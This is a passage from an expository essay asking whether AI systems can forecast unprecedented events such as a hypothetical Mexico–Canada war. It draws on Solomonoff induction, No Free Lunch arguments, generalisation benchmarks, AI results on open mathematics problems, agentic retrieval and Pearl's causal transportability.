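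In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias that leaves out no pattern a computer could produce. His method, Solomonoff induction, gives every possible program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit therefore halves a program's weight. As data arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight relative to the others, and those that ruled them out drop to zero. The prediction for the next item is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that the method escapes the counting argument because it does not treat every problem as equally likely.

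Suppose the shortest program for f₁ has 30 bits and the shortest for f₂ has 50 (these numbers are invented). Then f₁ starts with 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of f₂. If the next example shows an output of 9 for input 0, that single example rules out f₁ but not f₂.

The main argument for the method is that there is a limit on how badly it can do. For any sequence of data, the weighted average gives at least 2^−L times the probability that a program of L bits gives. If predictions are scored with the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, with logarithms to base 2, the average's total penalty is at most L bits more than the program's, however long the sequence. For a program of 100 bits, that is at most 0.0001 extra bits per prediction over a million predictions. The limit is much less reassuring for a single unprecedented event, because all 100 bits could fall on that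 one prediction.

### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Solomonoff's method to what a learner already knows. They call all the information available to the learner its "information vantage point", and represent it as a computer with a store of data that programs can read. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but three words are enough to identify it for someone with a copy on the shelf. Similarly, a short program can fetch an excellent weather model if the learner has internet access, but no short program can fetch next year's football results. The bias therefore favours what is accessible to the learner rather than what is simple in an absolute sense.

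Their Theorem 3 compares Solomonoff induction from a vantage point q with any other predictor p. On any data x,

penalty(Solomonoff with q) − penalty(p) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c

where I(p : x | q) is roughly the number of bits that the code of p would save in describing x to someone who already has q, and c is a constant that depends only on the choice of reference computer. To win by much more than c, a predictor must therefore contain information about the data that is missing from the vantage point. Suppose fighting will begin on one of 1,024 days and nothing in q favours any of them. A predictor whose code contains the right day has an advantage of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. A further theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create such information, even with the help of random numbers.

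The theorem does not guarantee accurate forecasts. If no available evidence indicates when or whether the war will come, the ideal predictor will do badly, and so will every realistic predictor. The theorem also applies only to predictions stated as probabilities. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a predictor that must answer yes or no can be wrong every time on a sequence designed to defeat it, even though one of two fixed rules, always answering yes or always answering no, would be right at least half the time.

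Even this ideal predictor can treat a long peace in two ways. If the peaceful years are the start of the sequence it is predicting, the probability it gives to war falls towards zero as the peace goes on. If they are background data and the sequence starts now, that probability never falls below a fixed level, however long the peace has lasted, because the predictor must do nearly as well over the coming years alone as every short program, including those that predict immediate war. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the first method is best for keeping the total penalty low over the whole history, and the second for keeping it low in the next episode. A defence planner cares about the next episode, but the theory doesn't determine how high the fixed level should be, because that depends on the reference computer.

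### Objections to Solomonoff induction

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with "grue" built in, "all emeralds are grue" could be shorter than "all emeralds are green". Defenders reply that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the choice of language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, answers that for any particular sequence, a different language can change the probability by any factor.

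Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity means little by itself, since any set of preferences is a preference for simplicity in some language. They include every language the learner has in the vantage point, so that a program can switch to a more suitable one using a few extra bits. This is a good answer to the worry that one has picked the wrong language. But people must still agree on a reference computer, and the constant c could matter a great deal when there is only one event to predict.

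More fundamentally, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next item and no general procedure can identify all of them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each item is an outcome to which the predictor assigned a probability of 50% or less. A computer could generate this sequence by a definite rule, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction.

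Ebtekar and colleagues present Solomonoff induction as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing power. They describe approximating it by running all programs at once and giving each one a share of computing time that halves with every extra bit of length. A 100-bit program that takes one second on its own would take about 4 × 10^22 years this way. A superintelligence would need a much faster method, and any shortcut would rely on assumptions about which programs are worth trying.

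Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Defenders answer the objection about computability with approximations that a computer can run, and the objection about language by arguing that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. But runnable approximations lose the guarantee of convergence, so the two answers don't work together. Theorem 3 avoids part of the dilemma because it doesn't rely on different languages converging. It still concerns an ideal that no machine can reach, and Sterkenburg argues that approximating the ideal is empty advice, since every computable method counts as an approximation to some version of it. Sterkenburg recommends studying the biases of actual learning methods and asking when those biases are appropriate.

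Other researchers think the real world removes most of the difficulty. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the world clearly has a lot of structure, which a preference for simple explanations exploits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise holds that such a preference is enough for learning from data that have a short description. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that real data often have simple structure, but they ask what the data are simple relative to, and why that should continue. Answering that simple rules have worked so far repeats the circular reasoning Hume identified, because it assumes that what worked in the past will keep working. Still, preferring simple explanations has worked very well in practice, and nobody has found a way to do without some such preference.

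### Learning and reasoning

The first step of the argument about superintelligence was that learning systems judge new cases by what they learned from old ones. That step leaves out the assumptions that connect old cases to new ones, which people need as much as machines do. An analyst might claim to be able to assess a Mexican invasion of Canada from geography alone, without data on past wars, because the army would need American permission to cross the United States and a great deal of fuel to reach Canada. The analyst can reason logically from these premises to a conclusion, but the premises are about the world, and they hold for a future war only if armies still run on fuel and the United States still controls its territory.

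A forecaster who uses base rates to estimate the chance of a war between Mexico and Canada assumes that they resemble other pairs of countries, while an analyst who reasons from geography assumes that certain mechanisms will keep working. The analyst's assumption is probably better here, for reasons that depend on cause and effect, but it doesn't follow from past data alone either. For questions about the world, the difference between learning and reasoning is largely a difference in the kind of assumption made. Pure mathematics is an exception, because a proof doesn't depend on the future resembling the past.

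No Free Lunch therefore can't show that people have an ability that machines lack. The counting argument does not depend on what the predictor is made of, so it applies equally to a brain. If it proved that an AI could not judge a war between Mexico and Canada, it would prove the same about every general and historian. People get their assumptions from evolution, upbringing and education. An AI system gets some of its assumptions from its design and others from text written by people who already held them.

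### Would enough data solve the problem?

Systems trained on enough data often work in practice, partly because familiar cases keep coming back. Suppose a learner has to apply a fixed rule to numbers drawn at random from 0 to 18. After 100 examples, the chance that the next number is one it hasn't seen is (18/19)^100, or about 0.4%, so a learner that only memorises answers will be right more than 99% of the time. Wolpert's theorems count only errors on unseen inputs. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that this removes any credit for reproducing the training examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that most learning theory counts errors on all inputs, including those already seen. That is a sensible measure for a spam filter, which meets many similar messages, but for an event without precedent only performance on unseen cases matters.

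If a learner gives all tables equal weight, more data never help it predict an unseen entry. Even when it knows 18 of the 19 entries, 19 tables still fit, one for each possible answer to the last. Hume similarly asked why a hundred cases should justify a conclusion that one doesn't, if they are all exactly like it.

With a suitable bias, more data help a great deal. Sterkenburg describes a theorem about any learner that starts with a list of possible processes and gives each some weight. If the true process is on the list, the learner's probabilities almost certainly converge on the correct ones as data from that process accumulate, even if it had very little weight at first. But the theorem does not apply if the true process is missing from the list, and it doesn't limit how long convergence takes. A war that happens once, under conditions that have just changed, may come long before the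 learner has recovered from a poor starting point.

More data of the same kind also can't show which rule is right when the rules disagree only about the new case. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell waterbirds from land birds by the water in the background. If every waterbird in the training pictures is on water and every land bird is on land, the bird's shape and the background predict the label equally well. A million more such pictures would not show which one to rely on, but a few pictures of ducks on grass would. Similarly, a thousand more wars between neighbours would reveal little about a war between two countries with a much stronger one between them. A few minor conflicts of that kind would be more useful. If there are none, the forecaster has to work from what is known about the parts of the war, such as blockades, supply lines and mediation, and assume that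 they behave in much the same way when they occur together.

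## Combining known parts into something new

There is no record of a war between Mexico and Canada, but there are plenty of records of at least five of its parts. Using them to predict how the war would go takes compositional generalisation, which means handling a new combination of parts that were learned separately. For example, someone who knows the words "purple" and "lighthouse" understands "purple lighthouse" without ever having seen one.

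| Part | A past case | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Supply over long distances | In 1982 Britain retook the Falkland Islands, about 13,000 kilometres from home | A country can fight very far away if it has enough ships and a base on the way |
| Passage through a third state | In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil | Even an ally may refuse |
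| Naval blockade | Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War took about two years to cause severe food shortages | A blockade works slowly and needs a strong navy |
| Alliance duties | In 1982 Argentina appealed to the Rio Treaty, a defence pact for the Americas, but the United States backed Britain | A treaty doesn't settle what its members will do |
| Trade disruption | Russian gas flowed through Ukraine to the rest of Europe until the end of 2024, nearly three years into the full-scale war | Enemies sometimes keep trading |

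Some of this carries over easily. Canada and the United States both belong to NATO, while Mexico announced in 2002 that it was leaving the Rio Treaty, so alliances would probably favour Canada. But the parts also affect one another in ways that their separate histories don't show.

### What is lost when parts interact

Suppose a Mexican landing in Canada needs four things: American tolerance of the fleet as it sails past, American spare parts, Canada's allies staying out, and enough export income to pay for fuel. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Now suppose the American government in effect decides all four, and will either allow everything or allow nothing. If each still has a 50% chance, the chance of getting all four is also 50%, eight times higher than before.

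The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The analyst can estimate P(A) and P(B) from separate records of A and B, but estimating P(B | A), the chance of B when A has also happened, requires cases in which both were present. Five parts can form 26 different groups of two or more, including ten pairs. Some of these groups have records. The Falklands War, for example, combined long supply lines with an appeal to a treaty, and Britain also declared an exclusion zone around the islands that worked much like a blockade. The analyst can learn more from one such case about how the parts affect each other than from a dozen cases with only one part each. Few cases, if any, combine all five with a much stronger country lying between the enemies.

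### Can neural networks recombine what they learn?

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can combine familiar parts reliably. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A mind that builds sentences by applying rules to symbols has this property automatically, since the same rule and symbols produce both sentences, but a neural network might learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain why human thought is systematic or explain it only by imitating a system of symbols and rules.

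Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in 2018. They invented a small language of 20,910 commands, such as "walk left and run twice", and trained networks to translate each command into a series of actions. When the test commands were a random sample, the networks got more than 99% right. Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on "jump" alone and on commands that used the other verbs in combinations, and tested them on commands that combined "jump" with other words. A person would immediately know how to "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new commands right. When the test commands needed longer series of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

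In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results from a network trained on a long stream of small invented languages, each of which it had to work out from a few examples. It followed instructions in a new language correctly about 82% of the time, compared with about 81% for people. It also mastered the "jump" test, but it still failed when the answers had to be longer than those in training. The network had no built-in rules for symbols and learned to recombine known parts because its training rewarded doing so, which weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection.

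Wars are harder to reason about than these tests in that a blockade may not affect every country the same way, whereas Lake and Baroni designed their language so that "twice" does the same thing to every verb. For example, Mexico could hardly cut off Canada's imports with a blockade while Canada's land border with the United States stayed open. An AI could combine words perfectly and still not know this.

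### The case that models fail outside their training

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks can generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he calls this the most important weakness of language models. He contrasts them with the seven-month-old infants in a 1999 experiment, who extrapolated in a way that standard networks of the time could not.

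Marcus was responding to Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). There, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and can't put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves, 7 need 127 and 10 need 1,023. In the other puzzles, the player swaps coloured counters along a row, ferries pairs of people across a river or restacks blocks. A simulator checked every move.

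Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain difficulty. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less working, even though they had room for more. Marcus reports that Anthropic's Claude solved fewer than 80% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 7 discs and almost none with 8, and Mirzadeh told him that giving a model the solution method did not help. Claude made about 100 correct moves in some Hanoi puzzles but failed after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. Apple's researchers suggested that the river-crossing puzzle was rarer in the training data.

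Random slips can't explain such a sudden failure. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if slips spoiled 20% of the attempts with seven discs, about 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the attempts with eight would still succeed.

Within days Alex Lawsen, with Claude as co-author, published a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It argued that the models were running out of space for their answers, and that some had written that they were stopping for this reason. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi moves, models could handle 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves. The reply also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes,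 but the point about the river puzzle is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated some of the tests, using only river puzzles that had a solution. Models could solve versions with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around 8 discs, even when they could give their moves a few at a time.

Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes on the puzzle with 8 discs. But he argues that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably, and that a general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. A reader of the article replied that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the puzzle with 8 discs.

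Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University ran a more controlled test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025). They trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models learned to change strings of letters step by step, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet or rotating the whole string by one place. They were always right on combinations of steps from their training, but only about 0.01% of the time on new combinations of the same steps. They also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training. A little extra training on the new cases fixed most failures. Zhao and colleagues concluded that written-out reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from training. However, their models were tiny and had trained only on these puzzles, and Lake and Baroni's work suggests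 that a network needs a wide variety of tasks to learn to recombine known parts.

Large models have shown a similar weakness. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested them with a question most children could answer: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. When only the two numbers changed, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 over 60 attempts ranged from almost 0 to almost 100%. Models had no such trouble with easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, so they could read the problem and add. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better, but their results still varied greatly depending on the numbers.

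Irrelevant details can also mislead a model. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test in which Apple researchers added useless facts to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Several models then did much worse. A question about a war comes with thousands of facts, most of them irrelevant. The same essay quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

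All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. The reasoning also becomes circular if every success is taken as proof that the problem was inside the training distribution, because then no result could count against Marcus. A fair test needs problems that are new by a standard both sides accept in advance. Open problems in mathematics come close, because no text in the training data contains their solutions.

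### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October. The papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. 42% also had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

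djbinder found no support for the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. One could suspect this because a single number can disprove a claim about all numbers, and a computer can try a great many. Among the top 300 problems, though, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share, 78 of 372, for OpenAI's October release.

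Much of this work seems to be recombination. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A Polish news report in GeekWeek, *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy*, also says that many of the papers joined ideas from distant branches of mathematics. One of the most important papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

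The proof of the full hypothesis began in a similar way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which Alpöge describes setting out to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting. He writes that Claude then went far ahead. Some experts see more than recombination in such results. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, said that Claude had solved another famous problem with tools that no human mathematician would have thought of using.

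These results are strong evidence that language models can go beyond the examples they learned from. Systems built on them have combined known methods in ways that experts had missed for decades, but people had already stated the problems. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster. Inventing it required asking the right questions, and the mathematician believes current AI would not have known how to do that. The similar difficulty in reasoning about a war is thinking of a way it could start that nobody has listed.

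### New games and easy questions

The AI researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a series of tests, to measure how well a system handles puzzles it hasn't seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the system looks at a few examples of coloured grids changing, works out the rule and applies it to another grid. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It puts the system in small interactive worlds without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to work out both by acting.

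Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the competition's results of 4 December. The winning entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and three other teams also passed 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special test setup.

How well an AI handles something new depends partly on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with what the organisers call a Provider Adapter.

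ARC-AGI-3 is closer to an unprecedented event than most tests are, because the system has to discover how an unfamiliar world works. But the system can learn the rules by trying actions and seeing what happens, which neither Mexico nor Canada could do with a war.

AI systems that do so well can still get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they solved every family when one right answer in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%.

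The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use, because it consists of questions that at least one model had got wrong. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and most assessments of a war would depend on text. The models have also improved significantly on these questions within six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Still, small error rates add up in a long argument. If each step is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step argument has no errors only 54% of the time.

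### A proof can be checked, a forecast of one war cannot

In mathematics, the best attempt matters more than the average one. OpenAI gave its system about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not said which problems the system failed to solve. A 9% success rate is very good for such problems, because a failed attempt does little harm and a correct proof remains correct however many failures came before it. By contrast, if an AI wrote 1,000 accounts of how a war between Mexico and Canada would go and one was right, nobody could tell which one it was.

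Checking a proof can be very fast. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and two organisations that support Lean confirmed it the next day, according to the Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on Root.cz. The original proof was 17.4 million lines long. Developers can also use such checks to train AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the result to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". They should help much less with questions about a war that happens at most once, because the answers are hard to test.

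Mathematics is also unusually well suited to recombination, because a proven theorem stays true whatever it is combined with. A statement about wars, such as "blockades work slowly", is true only under certain conditions, and a new combination of events may change those conditions.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* predicts that AI's advantage will shrink as a scientific field depends less on deduction and more on observation. According to the essay, AI has had less success in physics, where experiments decide between theories that are all mathematically possible. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

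Some parts of a war forecast are nearly as easy to check as a proof. A program can work out whether a fleet has enough fuel to sail from Veracruz to Halifax, or whether a plan requires the same ship to be in two places at once. An AI that is excellent at mathematics could do this far better than a human planner. These checks would show which plans are physically possible, but little about which of them a government would choose or how the enemy would react.

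### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Researchers can test a model on events that are new to it by training it only on text from before a certain year. They already know what happened later, so they can check its answers without waiting for events, such as wars, that may never happen. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

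Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a model of this kind in 2026. They trained it on English text from before 1931 and gave it 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest modern models. It gave lower probabilities to the words in descriptions of events after 1930 than to those in descriptions of earlier events. It could also solve a few very simple programming problems after seeing examples in Python, a language that did not exist until 1991. Most of its correct programs were short or made small changes to an example. This does combine known parts into something new, but it is far short of a discovery like Einstein's.

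Commercial models allow a cruder version of the same test, because their training data also stop at some date. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The earlier problems, or very similar ones, were probably in its training data. This result shows why a cutoff matters, though GPT-4 is much less capable than the models that solved open problems in 2026.

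Researchers could ask a model with a 1930 cutoff about war between hundreds of pairs of countries and compare its answers with what happened. This would reveal much more than one forecast about Mexico and Canada. However, much less text survives from before 1930, so a poor result might only mean that the model had too little training data. Facts from after 1930 can also slip in through modern introductions and wrongly dated books. Fiction in the training data, such as the 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs", might also include a weapon that did not yet exist without giving any reason to think it possible. Even a perfect experiment would test forecasts against only the one course that history took, in which a single accident could have changed many of the later wars.

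### Fetching the information that is missing

An AI does not have to rely on what it learned in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that some new cases are beyond any model that works alone, and that the remedy is to let it use outside resources. They define the set of inputs that a model could handle after any practical adjustment of its parameters:

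R = {x : some reachable setting of the parameters gives an expected error of at most ε on x}

Here x is an input, such as a question, and ε is the largest error the user will accept. Wang and colleagues call the edge of this set the "parameter coverage ceiling". They place two kinds of question beyond it. Some depend on facts that are neither in the model nor in the data available for adjusting it, such as yesterday's news or a private document. Others need exact computation that no practical parameter setting provides, such as multiplying very long numbers. The model can look up the news and multiply with a calculator. The Tower of Hanoi dispute is consistent with this, since models that couldn't list thousands of moves could write a program to do it.

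To be "agentic" in their sense, a system must recognise that a case is unfamiliar and in what way, choose between responses, be able to use something outside the model, and check the result and try again if the check fails. Access to a search engine alone is not enough. The possible responses include searching for information, using a tool, splitting the problem into parts, declining to answer and asking a person.

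Wang and colleagues then show that a system with outside resources can handle everything the model can handle alone, plus whatever the resources make possible, which they acknowledge is true by definition. The benefit therefore depends on what the resources contain. For the Mexico–Canada war, a search could find current troop numbers, the text of treaties, shipping data and this morning's statements from Washington, but not the date of the first battle, which nobody knows. Ebtekar and colleagues showed that, for prediction in general, clever processing does not replace information that is missing from everything the predictor can reach.

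Splitting a problem into parts can also fail when the parts affect one another. Wang and colleagues expect each part to be familiar to some method, so the system can solve the parts in turn and pass the results along. This works well for a doctor's question about a new drug and an unusual group of patients if good evidence on each can be combined, but badly if the drug affects that group in a way that neither body of evidence shows. The parts of a war may also affect one another in ways that evidence on each part doesn't show.

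The system can also fail to notice what it needs to look for. Wang and colleagues emphasise that language models often give fluent, confident and wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. A system that treats Mexico and Canada as an ordinary pair of trading partners might collect excellent data on both armies but never look for information on American permission. A possibility nobody has thought of has no obvious search term, although wide reading may turn it up by accident.

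Wang and colleagues concede two of the seven objections they discuss. One led them to withdraw their earlier claim that agentic methods include everything that better training can do. The other is that fetching information creates new ways to go wrong, since a search can return a false document and errors can build up over many steps. They reply that a person can inspect a document or a calculation, whereas a wrong answer from a model alone gives no clue to where it came from. This is useful in a war forecast, because an analyst who sees which figure the system used for the size of Mexico's army can compare it with other counts. But the analyst can check only what went into the forecast, which could still be wrong even if every figure is right.

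Larger models still need new information. Wang and colleagues accept that models generalise better as they grow, but no model can learn from its training text what happened after that text was written. New information matters most once events begin. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a short war depended mostly on whether the United States had broken down. An AI could raise its estimate to 90% if it learned from the news that the country was intact and had taken a side, or lower it to 20% if it learned that the American government had lost control of its territory. An AI that revised its forecast every hour as news arrived could therefore become much more accurate during the first days of a war that it had no good way to predict.

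## Causal models and changed conditions

A forecaster who uses the history of blockades, supply lines or mediation to forecast a war between Mexico and Canada has to know which past patterns would still hold in that war. That depends on why they held before, which a record of the patterns usually can't show.

### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first is association, or what one fact suggests about another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 international crises ended in war. Governments evacuated embassies before 40 of the 50 wars, and in 10 of the 950 crises that ended peacefully. Of the 50 crises with evacuations, 40 ended in war, so if a government has just evacuated an embassy during a crisis, the chance of war is 80%.

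The second level is intervention, or what would happen if someone changed something. Suppose a government evacuates an embassy during a crisis because of a local epidemic. If evacuations don't cause wars, the chance of war stays at 5%. Pearl writes P(war | evacuation) for the probability of war given that an evacuation is observed, and P(war | do(evacuation)) for the probability of war if someone intervenes to make an evacuation happen.

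The third level covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a case whose outcome we already know. One example is whether a war that followed an embassy evacuation would still have happened if the diplomats had stayed. This is harder to answer than a question about evacuations in general, because the outbreak of war is evidence about hidden features of that particular crisis.

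A causal model can answer all three kinds of question if it is complete enough. It has one equation for each variable, giving that variable's value in terms of its direct causes. In the embassy example, tension between the governments affects both evacuation and war. To find the effect of an intervention, the analyst deletes the equation for evacuation, sets evacuation to "yes" and leaves the other equations alone. Tension doesn't change, so neither does the chance of war.

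But records of past crises rarely show which causal model is right. The same 1,000 crises could have come from a world in which evacuations do provoke wars, perhaps because the other side takes them as a sign of an imminent attack. In that world, P(war | do(evacuation)) could be 80% instead of 5%. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally in 2022 that data from observing a system almost never determine the answers to all questions about intervening in it, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem.

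A forecaster who has learned only the association will do well as long as governments evacuate embassies for the usual reason, but will raise a false alarm when they evacuate one because of an epidemic. Even a pattern that reflects cause and effect can mislead if the conditions behind it become more or less common.

### Carrying a finding to a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal finding from one setting can be used in another, a property they call transportability. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles may be wrong for New York. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, though, researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by the share of New Yorkers of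 that age:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. P stands for probabilities in the old setting and P\* for those in the new one. Σ_z means that we work out the product for each value of z and add the results.

The same formula can carry a lesson from past wars to Mexico and Canada. Let x be "war breaks out between two countries", y "the war ends within 90 days" and z "a third state blocks passage". Suppose that 90% of past wars ended within 90 days when a third state blocked passage, and 40% did when none did. Suppose also that third states blocked passage in 10% of past wars, but that the United States would almost certainly do so here, with a probability of 95%. All these figures are invented. The chance of a short war is then

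past wars: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.45

Mexico and Canada: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.875

The chance of a short war almost doubles, even though neither blocked nor unblocked wars are shorter than before. A forecaster who knew only that 45% of past wars were short would miss this change.

The formula is valid only if z meets two conditions. First, once we know x and z, no other difference between the two settings can affect y. Pearl and Bareinboim call a variable with this property S-admissible. In this example, a blocked war between Mexico and Canada must be as likely to end within 90 days as any other blocked war, and the same must hold for unblocked wars.

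Second, x must not affect z. Age meets this condition because no treatment changes a patient's age. Blocking passage does not, since a third state usually decides whether to block an army after the war has begun. The formula then needs P\*(z | do(x)), the chance that the United States would block passage if the war broke out, in place of P\*(z). If the 95% is an estimate of that chance, the answer is still 0.875. The chance that the United States is blocking Mexican troops now, when none are trying to cross, would be the wrong one to use.

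The figures of 90% and 40% may also be too high for two countries that never wanted to fight. The formula requires the probability of a short war when war is imposed on two countries, as a researcher imposes a treatment in a trial. But governments often start wars because they expect to win quickly, so the wars that broke out may have been shorter than wars between randomly chosen countries would be.

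Pearl and Bareinboim also show that choosing z takes causal knowledge. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skills instead of age. These skills vary with age but don't affect the treatment or the outcome. New Yorkers have different scores. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just learn languages earlier, the researchers should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If the scores differ because the cities have different mixes of ages, they should adjust it. The recorded data can be the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the scores differ.

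An analyst can make such assumptions explicit by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and marking every variable whose mechanism may differ between the settings. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that takes any such diagram and returns a correct formula whenever one exists. Evidence from several settings can sometimes be combined even when no single setting is enough. For example, an analyst might take the effect of long supply lines from one war and the effect of outside mediation from another, if the diagram supports both steps.

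Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers would rather list reasons why a result might not carry over than state the assumptions under which it would, because explicit assumptions attract criticism. In a forecast of an unprecedented war, that criticism is a good reason to state the assumptions, because a critic who disagrees with the 87.5% can then say whether the mistake is in the 95%, the 90% or the assumption that blocked wars are alike.

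### When the mechanism itself has changed

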